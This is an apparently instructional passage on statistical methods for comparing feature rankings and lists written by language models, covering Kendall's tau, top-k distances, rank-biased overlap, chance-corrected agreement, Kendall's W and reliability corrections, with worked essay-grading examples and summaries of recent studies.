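Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so both rankings must contain the same items. Lists that models write freely rarely do. Even with generous matching, the two essay-grading lists share only four of their six distinct features, because only Model A lists "vocabulary range" and only Model B lists "counterarguments". A researcher can drop the unmatched features, assign them a rank, use a measure designed for incomplete lists, or ask the models to rank one common list.

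### Dropping unmatched features or ranking them last

Dropping the two unmatched features leaves four, which give a tau of 0.33. Tau would still be 0.33 if Model A had ranked vocabulary first instead of last, even though Model A's top feature would then be missing from Model B's list.

Another option is to rank every absent feature just below the end of the list. With lists of five, counterarguments gets rank 6 in Model A's list, and vocabulary gets rank 6 in Model B's. Both rankings now have six features, and tau rises to 0.60. This rule does take account of which features each list contains, so tau would fall to 0.07 if Model A had ranked vocabulary first.

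The rule fails when the lists share few features. Suppose two models each list five features and have none in common. Model A ranks its own five above all of Model B's, and Model B does the reverse, so all 25 pairs with one feature from each list are discordant. The other 20 pairs are tied in one list or the other.

| | Essay lists | Two lists of five with nothing in common |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct features | 6 | 10 |
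| Concordant pairs | 12 | 0 |
| Discordant pairs | 3 | 25 |
| Pairs tied in one list or the other | 0 | 20 |
| Tau-b | 0.60 | −0.71 |

Each list has 10 tied pairs out of 45, so tau-b is −25/√(35 × 35), or −0.71. A reader would take this to mean that the models rank the features in nearly opposite orders, but neither model ranked any of the other's features. Tau-b can be negative even when the lists partly agree. For example, two lists of five that share only their top feature have a tau-b of −0.27.

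In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) wanted to pick small sets of training examples for language models. They used a sparse autoencoder to rank 65,536 internal features of Gemma 3 12B by importance in each of two large collections of examples. Features ranked higher if their activity was strong on average and consistent. Both rankings used the same autoencoder, so the features didn't need to be matched. They compared the top *k* features of each ranking using Spearman's rho, and gave any feature missing from one list a rank of *k* + 1 in that list.

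| Features compared | Share in common | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| top 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| top 50 | 66% | 0.63 |
| top 100 | 45% | 0.21 |
| top 200 | 27% | −0.19 |
| top 500 | 41% | −0.44 |
| top 1,000 | 64% | −0.31 |
| all 65,536 | 100% | 0.91 |

Swift and Psounis say that the negative correlations are an artifact of the rule. Rho for the same two rankings is 0.91 when they are compared in full and −0.44 when they are cut to the top 500. The rankings share nearly the same proportion of features in the top 50 as in the top 1,000, but rho is clearly positive at one cutoff and clearly negative at the other. Even if the 643 shared features in the top 1,000 had been in exactly the same order, with the unshared features spread evenly through each list, rho would have been only about 0.05.

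The artifact was avoidable here because the full rankings contained the true position of every absent feature. Lists written by language models usually have no corresponding full ranking.

### A distance for top-k lists

Search engines raise the same problem, since two engines' first ten results are rarely the same ten pages. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, adapted Kendall's tau to this case by giving every pair of items a penalty and adding up the penalties:

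- If both items are on both lists, the penalty is 0 when the order is the same and 1 when it is opposite.
- If both are on one list and only one of them is on the other, the second list implicitly ranks the item it contains higher. The penalty is 0 if the first list agrees and 1 if it doesn't.
- If each item is on a different list, the penalty is 1.
- If both are on one list and neither is on the other, the second list says nothing about their order. The penalty is a number *p* between 0 and 1, which the researcher chooses.

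Fagin and colleagues call *p* = 0 optimistic and *p* = 1/2 neutral. They prove that *p* = 0 gives the smallest distance over all possible orders of the missing items, and that *p* = 1/2 gives the average.

The distance between the essay lists is 3, with 1 from each of three pairs: thesis and evidence, organisation and grammar, and vocabulary and counterarguments. None of the pairs is of the last kind, so *p* makes no difference. The largest possible distance between two lists of five is 25 + 20*p*, or 35 with the neutral penalty, and it occurs when the lists have nothing in common. The distance between the essay lists is therefore about 9% of the maximum.

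The same discordant pairs produced the tau-b of −0.71, but a distance has no negative values that a reader could mistake for opposition. The distance is also smaller for a list of five and its reverse (10) than for two lists of five with nothing in common (35), whereas tau-b is lower for the reversed list (−1) than for the unrelated ones (−0.71). The distance seems more sensible for feature lists, since two models that name the same five features in opposite orders still agree on what to measure.

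Fagin and colleagues also place absent items at position *k* + 1 in their version of Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item moves between the lists. This causes no problem there, because a large value means only that the lists are far apart.

Under the pair-based distance, two lists can each be close to a third and still be far from each other. Suppose one model lists thesis and evidence, a second lists thesis and organisation, and a third lists organisation and grammar. The first two lists are 1 apart and the last two are 2 apart, but the first and third are at least 4 apart. A researcher studying three or more models should therefore compare every pair directly instead of comparing each model with a single reference model.

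The distance also gives every position equal weight. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii) adds weights for positions and for individual items, so that misplacing an important item near the top adds more to the distance.

### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete, share only some items, and matter most at the top. It uses the share of features that two lists have in common among their top *d*, which is the "feature agreement" of the previous section. RBO calculates this share at every depth and takes a weighted average:

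$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

$A_d$ is the agreement at depth *d*, and *p* is the persistence (unrelated to Fagin and colleagues' penalty). RBO models a reader who looks at the first item and then continues to each further item with probability *p*. On average this reader looks at 1/(1 − *p*) items, which is 5 if *p* is 0.8 and 10 if *p* is 0.9. RBO is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists.

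The essay lists have agreements of 0, 1, 0.67, 1 and 0.80 at depths 1 to 5. With *p* = 0.8, the weights are 0.200, 0.160, 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082, so the five depths contribute 0.41. The remaining weight of 0.33 belongs to depths the lists don't reach. The usual solution is to assume the agreement stays at its last value, which adds 0.33 × 0.80, or 0.26. RBO is then 0.68 when calculated from the unrounded values.

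It is also possible to calculate a lower bound, which assumes that the unseen parts have nothing in common, and an upper bound, which assumes that they match as well as possible. The formulas are in Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. For the essay lists, and for two lists with the same five features in opposite orders, they give:

| Persistence | Essay lists | Bounds for the essay lists | Same five features, reversed |
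|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.74 |

A persistence of 0.9 is a common choice for search results, but it doesn't suit lists of five features. Well over half of the weight falls on ranks the lists don't have, and the essay lists score the same as a complete reversal. A lower persistence separates the two cases, but it makes the score depend mostly on the top two or three features. A study should report the persistence it uses and, for short lists, the bounds too.

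Breaking ties alphabetically can also inflate RBO, because it puts tied features in the same order in both lists. Corsi and Urbano compared about 9,000 pairs of search rankings with ties and found that how ties were handled sometimes changed RBO substantially. Their three versions of RBO give different results if, for example, Model A ties thesis and evidence for first place and Model B puts evidence first. The agreement at depth 1 is 0.67 if the tied features are treated as sharing first place, 0.50 if it is averaged over both ways of breaking the tie, and 0.71 with a correction like the one in tau-b. The averaged version suits comparisons with a reference ranking, and the corrected version suits comparisons between two models when neither is the reference.

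### Semantic R-precision

All the measures so far require matching features between the lists first. Semantic R-precision instead combines meaning and order in a single score. *Meaning in Order, Order in Meaning* (Venturini and Kinkel, 2025) presents it for keyphrases, the short phrases that summarise what a document is about. If the reference list has *R* phrases, the measure scores only the first *R* phrases of the system's list and averages their scores. A phrase gets 1 if it matches a reference phrase exactly, ignoring word endings. Otherwise it gets its average cosine similarity to the *k* most similar reference phrases, with a recommended *k* of 3.

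In one example, the reference phrases are "neural networks", "machine translation" and "deep learning", and the system's list starts with "machine translation", "AI systems" and "neural computation". The system's first phrase gets 1.00 and the next two get 0.67 each, so the average score is 0.78. Its fourth and fifth phrases don't count.

A feature's position therefore affects the score only by determining whether the feature falls within the first *R*. If Model A's essay list is the reference, *R* is 5 and all five of Model B's features count equally, so reversing Model B's list would not change the score.

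Averaging over three references also lowers the scores of good paraphrases. In an invented example, "grammatical accuracy" has a cosine of 0.80 with "grammar errors" and 0.40 and 0.30 with the next closest features. Its score is 0.50 because the average includes two unrelated features. With *k* = 1 it would be 0.80. In tests on 1,000 scientific abstracts, Venturini and Kinkel found that raising *k* from 1 to 3 lowered the median score from 0.50 to 0.35. They still recommend *k* = 3 because the resulting scores correlate better with a wider range of existing measures.

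Venturini and Kinkel compared semantic R-precision with ten other measures on the output of eight keyphrase systems. Its correlations with other meaning-based measures, including BERTScore, were mostly between 0.6 and 0.85. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measures, found two. One covered exact matches and ranking quality, and the other was almost entirely BERTScore. Semantic R-precision had a correlation of 0.77 with the first dimension and 0.47 with the second. These results show that it resembles established measures, but Venturini and Kinkel have not yet tested it against human judgments.

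A researcher can't tell from a low score alone whether a system ordered its list badly, was too general, or stopped early. In one of Venturini and Kinkel's cases, a system found all three reference phrases but ranked them fourth to sixth, and scored 0.06. In another, a system broke phrases such as "mobile ad hoc networks" into single words and scored 0.25. A third system gave five relevant phrases for a document with 18 reference phrases and scored 0.19. Venturini and Kinkel attribute this to low similarity scores for four of the five phrases. But their formula divides by 18, so even five perfect phrases would have scored only 0.28, and the list's short length may explain most of the result.

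### Asking every model to rank the same list

The most direct fix is to merge the models' lists and ask each model to rank the merged list. Tau can then be computed without any assumptions about absent features. This slightly changes what is being measured, since a model may rank a feature highly when shown it but never list it unprompted. It also requires each model to return the whole merged list.

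Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, had trouble with that last requirement. To predict loan defaults from 24 features, such as income and credit score, they trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. For each of 500 loans, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the features by how much they had contributed to the prediction. The language models saw the borrower's details and the predicted risk, but not the predictive model.

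Gemini often returned only one or two features, and none of its roughly 2,000 responses contained all 24, so Geng and colleagues left it out of the full-ranking analysis. Ranking the missing features last wouldn't have solved the problem, because a list with one feature, even the correct top one, can't have a tau-b above 0.29 with a full ranking of 24. Newer models would probably complete such a list more reliably, but a study should still check the length of every response before calculating anything.

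The two remaining models did little better than chance at finding the features that mattered most to XGBoost according to SHAP, unless the prompt included worked examples. By chance, two sets of *k* features out of 24 share *k*/24 of their features on average.

| Share of features in common with SHAP, no examples given | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
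| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| random sets | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

GPT-4-turbo's overlap of 0.82 for the top 20 features is slightly worse than random, although it looks like strong agreement. With two worked examples in the prompt, its overlap for the top five rose to 0.42, and Claude's rose to 0.32.

Geng and colleagues calculated tau only over the features that both top-*k* lists contained. Without examples, GPT-4-turbo's mean tau was 0.25 for the top five and 0.07 for the top 20. The higher value for the top five, where the lists overlap least, probably comes from a small number of feature pairs in a minority of loans. The overlap there was 0.23, or about one shared feature on average, and tau can't be calculated with fewer than two. When the researchers asked for only four features, 85% of GPT-4-turbo's lists shared at most one with SHAP's top four.

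### How matching errors change the ranking score

When Geng and colleagues asked the models to copy a ranking, all but one of 3,000 responses were perfect. In the other, Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". A program that matches exact names would treat this as one missing feature and one new one. If it dropped both, tau would still be 1. If it ranked absent features last, tau would be 0.95 if the misnamed feature were in 21st place and 0.69 if it were in first, even though the model had the order right.

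Matching is much less certain for lists that models write freely. The next table shows the essay lists under four matchings. The last matching also pairs "vocabulary range" with "counterarguments", as a one-to-one matching without a cut-off would, because they are the only features left.

| Features matched | Shared | Tau, unmatched dropped | Tau-b, absent ranked last | Top-k distance (neutral) | RBO (persistence 0.8) |
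|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical names only | 2 | −1.00 | 0.08 | 13 | 0.46 |
| also the grammar features | 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.57 |
| also organisation with paragraph order | 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.68 |
| also vocabulary with counterarguments | 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.76 |

Every row compares the same lists from the models. Tau changes the most of the four measures because unmatched features are dropped, so each decision about a match adds or removes several of the few pairs being compared. RBO changes the least, though it rises from 0.46 to 0.76. The clearly wrong match in the last row improves three of the four scores and leaves the other unchanged.

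A matcher can also find the features that two lists share but pair them incorrectly. If it matched "organisation" with "grammatical accuracy" and "grammar errors" with "paragraph order", the number of shared features would still be four, but tau calculated without the unmatched features would rise from 0.33 to 0.67. The effect on tau depends on how far apart the confused features are in the rankings. In two identical rankings of 20 features, swapping the partners of two neighbouring features lowers tau from 1 to 0.99, while swapping the partners of the first and last features lowers it to 0.61.

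A significance test on tau takes the matching between features as given, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about which features match. A researcher can get a better idea of this uncertainty by recalculating the score under each matching that a careful reader might accept.

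## Chance agreement and a model's agreement with itself

A tau of 0.5 between two models' rankings should be compared with the score unrelated rankings would get, called the chance baseline, and with the score each model gets against itself when it repeats the task. A model's agreement with itself limits its agreement with other models, because a ranking that changes from run to run can't consistently match another model's ranking.

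### Shuffled rankings and harder baselines

The simplest way to find the floor for a ranking measure is to shuffle one ranking many times and recalculate the score each time. This isn't necessary for tau, because its chance distribution is known and centred on zero, but it is for many other measures. The two essay-grading lists have a rank-biased overlap of 0.68 with a persistence of 0.8. Across all 120 possible orders of Model B's five features, the average overlap is 0.59, and 27 orders score at least as high as the real one. Most of the 0.68 therefore comes from the features that the lists share rather than from how the models ranked them.

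For descriptions, the chance level comes from mismatched pairs in the same study, so it depends on how similar the mismatched features are. Pairing "spelling errors" with "grammar errors" makes a much harder test than pairing it with "counterarguments". *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026), which compares image and text embeddings, uses both random and semantically close mismatches.

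Shuffling can also set the chance baseline too low. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) looked for physical quantities inside neural networks trained to solve physics equations. Shuffling a quantity's values across points in space and time destroyed its smoothness, and because almost any network computes smooth functions, every quantity then passed the test easily. *PHYSSAE* replaced the shuffled baseline with untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. One term of an equation could still be recovered well from the network trained on that equation (an R² of 0.66), while 95% of the comparison networks scored below 0.08.

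The equivalent for feature lists is a list made from different data on the same topic. If Model A's list for one set of essays overlaps as much with Model B's list for another set as with Model B's list for the same set, the models probably agree about essays in general, not about anything particular to that set. A researcher can also draw random lists from a pool of plausible features, such as all those that several models name when asked about essay quality. The draws should favour common features, because nearly every list about essays includes the thesis.

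### The overlap of two random sets

The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one. Suppose two models each pick *k* features at random from the same *N*. Each feature in the first set has a *k*/*N* chance of being in the second, so the sets share *k*²/*N* features on average. Together they contain 2*k* features minus the shared ones. The expected overlap is therefore roughly

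$$E[J] \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

For the top 10 of 250 features, the two sets share 0.4 features on average, and the expected overlap is 10/490, or 0.02. (The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another. The exact figure is 0.021.)

When chance agreement is this low, a small overlap can be strong evidence of real agreement. Two top-10 sets that share three features have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.18, but random sets would share that many only about 0.5% of the time. This probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses the same distribution to test whether sets of ten components inside a language model overlap more than expected by chance.

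Chance agreement also rises with *k*. In a review with 60 different words, two random sets of five words have an expected overlap of 0.04, and two sets of ten have 0.09. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compares the most important words for different text classifiers. Its graphs include a line for random sets at each value of *k*, so a reader can see how much of any rise is due to chance.

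Lists that models write freely have no obvious *N*, and the floor depends heavily on what the researcher assumes. The essay lists share four of their five features, for an overlap of 0.67. The table shows how that compares with random lists from pools of different sizes:

| Features in the pool | Shared by chance | Expected Jaccard | Probability of sharing at least four | Essay lists' overlap, corrected for chance |
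|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.45 | 29% | 0.39 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 0.26 | 5% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.61 |

The last column is (*J* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *J* is the observed overlap and *E* is the overlap expected by chance. It is 0 at chance and 1 for identical sets. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) also corrects Jaccard overlaps for chance, so it can combine questions with different numbers of answer options.

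Van der Ben and colleagues instead divide the observed overlap by the expected overlap and call the result lift. A lift of 1 means chance-level agreement for any pool, but the maximum depends on the sizes of the pool and the sets. Two identical sets have a lift of 49 when each contains ten of 250 features, but 3.8 when each contains five of 12. So a lift of 3 is close to perfect agreement in the small pool but weak agreement in the large one.

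### Annotators who choose sets of features

Studies in which human annotators give sets of answers have long needed to correct for chance agreement. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had people link phrases in car advertisements to features in the manufacturer's catalogue. An annotator saw a phrase such as "heated seats" and about 16 candidate features, and could select none, one or several. Several answers could be right because the catalogues often list one feature under more than one name.

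Ventirozos and colleagues measured agreement in four ways, first between two humans and then between a human and Gemini 3.6 Flash:

| Measure | Two humans | Human and model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sets | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| Dice overlap | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha with MASI | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Requiring identical sets is a strict standard, because one extra selection counts as complete disagreement, and it becomes stricter as the sets grow. The model matched the human on 82% of the phrases that the human had linked to nothing, but on only 14% of those with four or more links. Feature lists with five or ten entries would match exactly so rarely that the measure would be almost useless.

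Dice overlap, which is the same calculation as the F1 score for lists, gives partial credit. It doesn't correct for chance.

Cohen's kappa does, by treating every candidate as a separate yes-or-no decision:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each says yes. About 92% of the decisions in the car study were "no". If one annotator rejected everything and another rejected 92% of candidates, they would agree 92% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

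Krippendorff's alpha compares whole sets. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average distance between two annotators' answers to the same task, and $D_e$ is the average distance between answers paired at random. The distance can be any suitable measure. MASI, which was designed for sets, is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap multiplied by a second factor. This factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something extra, and 0 if they share nothing.

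The second factor greatly affects the distance. The essay lists overlap by 0.67, but each has a feature that the other lacks, so their MASI distance is 1 − 0.67 × 1/3, or 0.78. If Model B had listed only the four shared features, the distance would have been 1 − 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.47. MASI suits studies in which one annotator is more thorough than another. It heavily penalizes two long lists when each has just one feature that the other lacks.

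The often-quoted figure of 0.64 for the car study is kappa, and the coefficient designed for sets is lower, at 0.56. In about a quarter of the 118 human pairs, the sets overlapped but one annotator had linked more. In another 22%, the sets had nothing in common, usually because one annotator had left out what the other linked. These disagreements lower kappa less because both annotators still rejected most of the 16 candidates, and kappa counts shared rejections as agreement.

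Agreement between people also provides a ceiling for the model, which agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another. But the comparisons between people covered 108 tasks and the model's comparison covered 1,301, so Ventirozos and colleagues conclude only that the model is as reliable as an additional annotator.

To use kappa on feature lists, a researcher has to decide which features the models could have listed but didn't. With a pool of 12 possible features, the essay lists have a kappa of 0.66. If the pool contains only the six features that appear on at least one list, kappa is −0.20, because there is no feature that both models left out. Using the models' merged lists as the pool will therefore make agreement look far too low.

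Alpha has the opposite problem if the study covers unrelated topics. Some random pairs would then match an essay list with a car list, which share nothing, so almost any agreement on essays would look impressive. The random pairs should come from similar tasks.

### Kendall's W for several rankings

When a model ranks the same features many times, Kendall's W can summarise the agreement in one number. For *m* rankings of *n* features, let $R_i$ be the sum of feature *i*'s ranks. If the rankings agree, some features have very low sums and others very high ones. If they don't, all the sums lie close to the mean, $\bar{R} = m(n+1)/2$. W measures how far the sums spread out, as a share of the maximum:

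$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Suppose a model ranks four essay features in three runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thesis | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| evidence | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| organisation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| grammar | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The mean sum is 7.5, the squared deviations add up to 35, and W is 12 × 35/(9 × 60), or 0.78.

W is directly related to Spearman's rho. If $\bar{r}$ is the average rho over all pairs of rankings, and there are no ties,

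$$W = \frac{1+(m-1)\bar{r}}{m} \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

The three pairs of runs have rhos of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40, which average 0.67, and (1 + 2 × 0.67)/3 is again 0.78.

Unrelated rankings have an average rho of 0, so their average W is 1/*m*. With two rankings, random orders give an average W of 0.5, and W is 0 only when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) incorrectly describes a W of 0 as meaning that rankings are essentially random.

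The same W can therefore mean very different things in different studies:

| W | Average rho with 5 rankings | With 30 rankings | With 100 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) used five evaluators, so the floor for W was 0.20. W was 0.38 for how persuasive the texts were and 0.24 for how shareable they were, equivalent to average rhos of 0.22 and 0.05. The agreement was statistically significant in eight of nine conditions, but with around 90 texts to rank, even weak agreement can be significant. The evaluators saw each text only two or three times, which probably lowered the figures.

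*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, accounts for chance agreement more carefully. It checks whether changes to the prompt alter how the models rank. By chance, W would average 0.50 for changes with two versions and 0.14 for those with seven. *GYROval* therefore generates 20,000 sets of random rankings for each case and reports the mean and 95th percentile of the resulting W values alongside the observed W.

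### How much models change from run to run

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this on a large scale. They wanted language models to predict a person's answer to a survey question from a few of that person's other answers. To choose which answers to use, they had each model score every other question in the survey from 0 to 100 for importance. They used six models from the Qwen and Llama families, four surveys, and 20 target questions per survey.

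Four of the models repeated each task 100 times, and the two largest did so 30 times. Mean W was between 0.25 and 0.50. Random rankings would give a mean W of about 0.01 for 100 runs and 0.03 for 30, so these rankings were clearly not random. The average rho between two runs was about 0.22 to 0.49, which is low for a model compared with itself. A rho of 0.3 between single runs of two of these models would therefore be very little evidence about whether the models differed.

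W was higher for the US General Social Survey than for the other three surveys. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that this may be because it has the fewest questions (207, compared with 337 to 582), and so fewer possible rankings. But the average W of random rankings is 1/*m* for a list of any length, and a shorter list only makes extreme values more likely. That survey's questions may instead have been easier for the models to rank.

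Averaging many runs helps enormously. If two single runs have a correlation of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation between two averages of *m* runs each:

$$r_m = \frac{m r}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With an *r* of 0.24, averages of five runs would correlate at about 0.61, and averages of 100 runs at about 0.97. Fröhling and colleagues chose questions by their average scores, so their final choices were probably much more stable than you would expect from W.

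In a second test, the models picked the five most important questions directly. For the smallest model in each family, the most popular question appeared in only about 15% of runs, compared with 57% for Llama 3.3 70B. Even random picks would also produce some agreement here. With hundreds of questions and 100 runs, the most popular question would appear in roughly 5 to 8 runs by luck. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones were often more stable, so current models may do better.

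The way a researcher asks for a ranking also matters. Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, had GPT-5 nano rank features by how interesting it would be if they predicted an outcome, such as whether an office was occupied. One method asked for the full ranking at once. The other asked the model to compare two features at a time, and ranked them by how many comparisons they won. Sato produced 20 rankings with each method and calculated the average tau between runs:

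| Dataset | Direct ranking | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Office occupancy (5 features) | 0.62 ± 0.37 | 0.85 ± 0.13 |
| Paper citations (7 features) | 0.69 ± 0.34 | 0.77 ± 0.14 |

For office occupancy, two direct rankings put 81% of feature pairs in the same order on average, compared with 93% for the pairwise method. Agreement between direct rankings also varied more. If the ± figures are standard deviations, at least one pair of direct rankings must have had a tau of 0.2 or less.

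Part of the pairwise method's advantage probably comes from using more calls to the model. Five features make ten pairs, so each pairwise ranking combines at least ten answers if every pair is compared. The average rho between single direct rankings was 0.71. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the rho between averages of five direct rankings would be about 0.92, the same as for the pairwise method. A fair test would give both methods the same number of calls.

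### What to change between runs

Perfect agreement between a model's repeated runs can be uninformative if the prompt never changes. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose sets of genes. Repeated runs under identical conditions had an overlap of 1.00, but small changes in the prompt's wording often produced very different sets. If the ceiling came only from repeating the same prompt, a researcher might attribute a difference between two models to the models when a rewording would have caused just as large a difference within one of them.

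Repeated runs should therefore vary whatever ought not to matter, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the features, and the sample of essays. The results from van der Ben and colleagues show how much the choice affects the ceiling. They scored descriptions of about 250 internal features while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They summarised consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. For the small model Pythia-160M, it was:

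| What changed | Predicting how active a feature is | Predicting whether it is active |
|---|---|---|
| random sample of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| model that wrote the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Changing the model made much less difference than changing the examples. Descriptions by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini scored fairly consistently when both models worked from the same examples, but Gemini Flash's own descriptions scored inconsistently when the examples changed. On most of the measures, the ten best-scoring features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another around as much as expected by chance, or less. With reworded descriptions, the lift (overlap relative to chance) reached about 44 in the best cases, equivalent to sharing more than nine of the ten features.

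Agreement between models can exceed a model's agreement with itself if the models share a sample and the repeated runs don't. Self-agreement is the right upper limit for agreement between models only if the researcher uses one sample throughout or draws a new one for every run of every model. With one sample, the researcher learns only whether the models differ on that sample. Drawing new samples tests whether the difference would hold up on other data.

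### Correcting for unreliability

Noise within each model lowers the correlation between them. Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904, which divides the observed correlation by the highest value that the noise would allow:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the models, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are each model's correlation with itself. If the models have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and each model has a correlation of 0.6 with itself, the corrected value is 0.5/√(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.83. The underlying rankings may be quite similar, even though single runs of the two models correlate at only 0.5.

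Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, applied this correction to internal features. They measured how widely the text that influences a feature is spread, since a feature that reacts to one word needs less context than one that recognises uncertainty. They ranked 2,000 features per autoencoder on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and Python code, then checked whether the rankings agreed. To estimate reliability, they split each feature's examples from one type of text into two halves and compared the resulting rankings. For layers about halfway through three models, the results were:

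| Model | Observed rho | Ceiling | Corrected rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Noise explains some of Llama's low figure, but Llama's corrected rho is still well below the others, so its features do seem to rank differently on different kinds of text.

The correction may raise rho slightly too much, because rankings from half the examples are noisier than rankings from all of them, and Lin and colleagues don't mention adjusting for this. Adjusting with the Spearman–Brown formula would raise Llama's ceiling from 0.76 to about 0.86 and lower its corrected rho to about 0.47.

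Corrected values are also sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. In the worked case, the result would be 1.00 if both reliabilities were 0.5, and an impossible 1.25 if they were 0.4. With only a few runs or a short list, a researcher can't estimate reliability precisely enough to distinguish these cases. The formula also assumes that the two models' errors are independent. If both models rank features from the same unrepresentative sample, their rankings may shift in the same direction, which would raise the observed correlation.

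For tau, the correction is only approximate, because Spearman derived it for ordinary correlations between scores. Suppose the scores behind the rankings are normally distributed and have the correlations in the worked case:

| Measure | Between models | Within each model | Formula's result | True value without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
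| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The formula works well for rho but greatly overstates tau. A study that reports tau should either apply the correction to rho instead or show the uncorrected tau between models next to the tau within each model.

### Telling a real difference from noise

The most direct approach is to run each model several times and compare all the runs. With ten runs each, there are 45 pairs within Model A, 45 within Model B, and 100 between the models. If the models differ, the pairs between them should agree less than the pairs within them. In this invented example, the rho between models is the same in both cases:

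| | Within A | Within B | Between models | Expected between models if only noise differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Case 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In case 1, the models clearly rank the features differently. In case 2, Model A agrees with Model B about as well as Model B agrees with itself, so there is no evidence that the models differ, but rankings this noisy could hide a moderate difference. Averaging more runs per model would reduce the noise.

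To test whether the gap is larger than chance, a researcher can repeatedly shuffle the runs' model labels, recalculate the gap, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. The 190 pairs aren't independent, since each run appears in 19 of them, but shuffling whole runs accounts for this. The number of runs limits how low the p-value can be. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so with three runs per model the p-value can't be lower than 10%. With four per model there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 3%.

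The same procedure works for lists with different features, with the Jaccard overlap or the average similarity of matched descriptions as the measure of agreement. Comparisons within and between models must use the same measure, because different measures can give different estimates of how stable a result is. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that two sets of importance scores can be numerically close and still have different top features.

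Levy and colleagues compared software-agent features across repeated runs of the same model and across different models, but they scored the first comparison by string matching and the second by embedding similarity. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the models differed from one another more than one model differed from itself. Scoring the repeated runs with the same embeddings would have provided a ceiling for the agreement to expect between models.

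## Features described alike that pick out different things

Cosine similarity and BERTScore compare features' descriptions, but a teacher who grades with a feature relies on the scores it gives to essays. Two features can share a description yet pick out different essays, or pick out the same essays despite having unrelated descriptions. In a standard example from philosophy, "has a heart" and "has kidneys" differ in meaning but apply to roughly the same animals.

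### Correlating feature values

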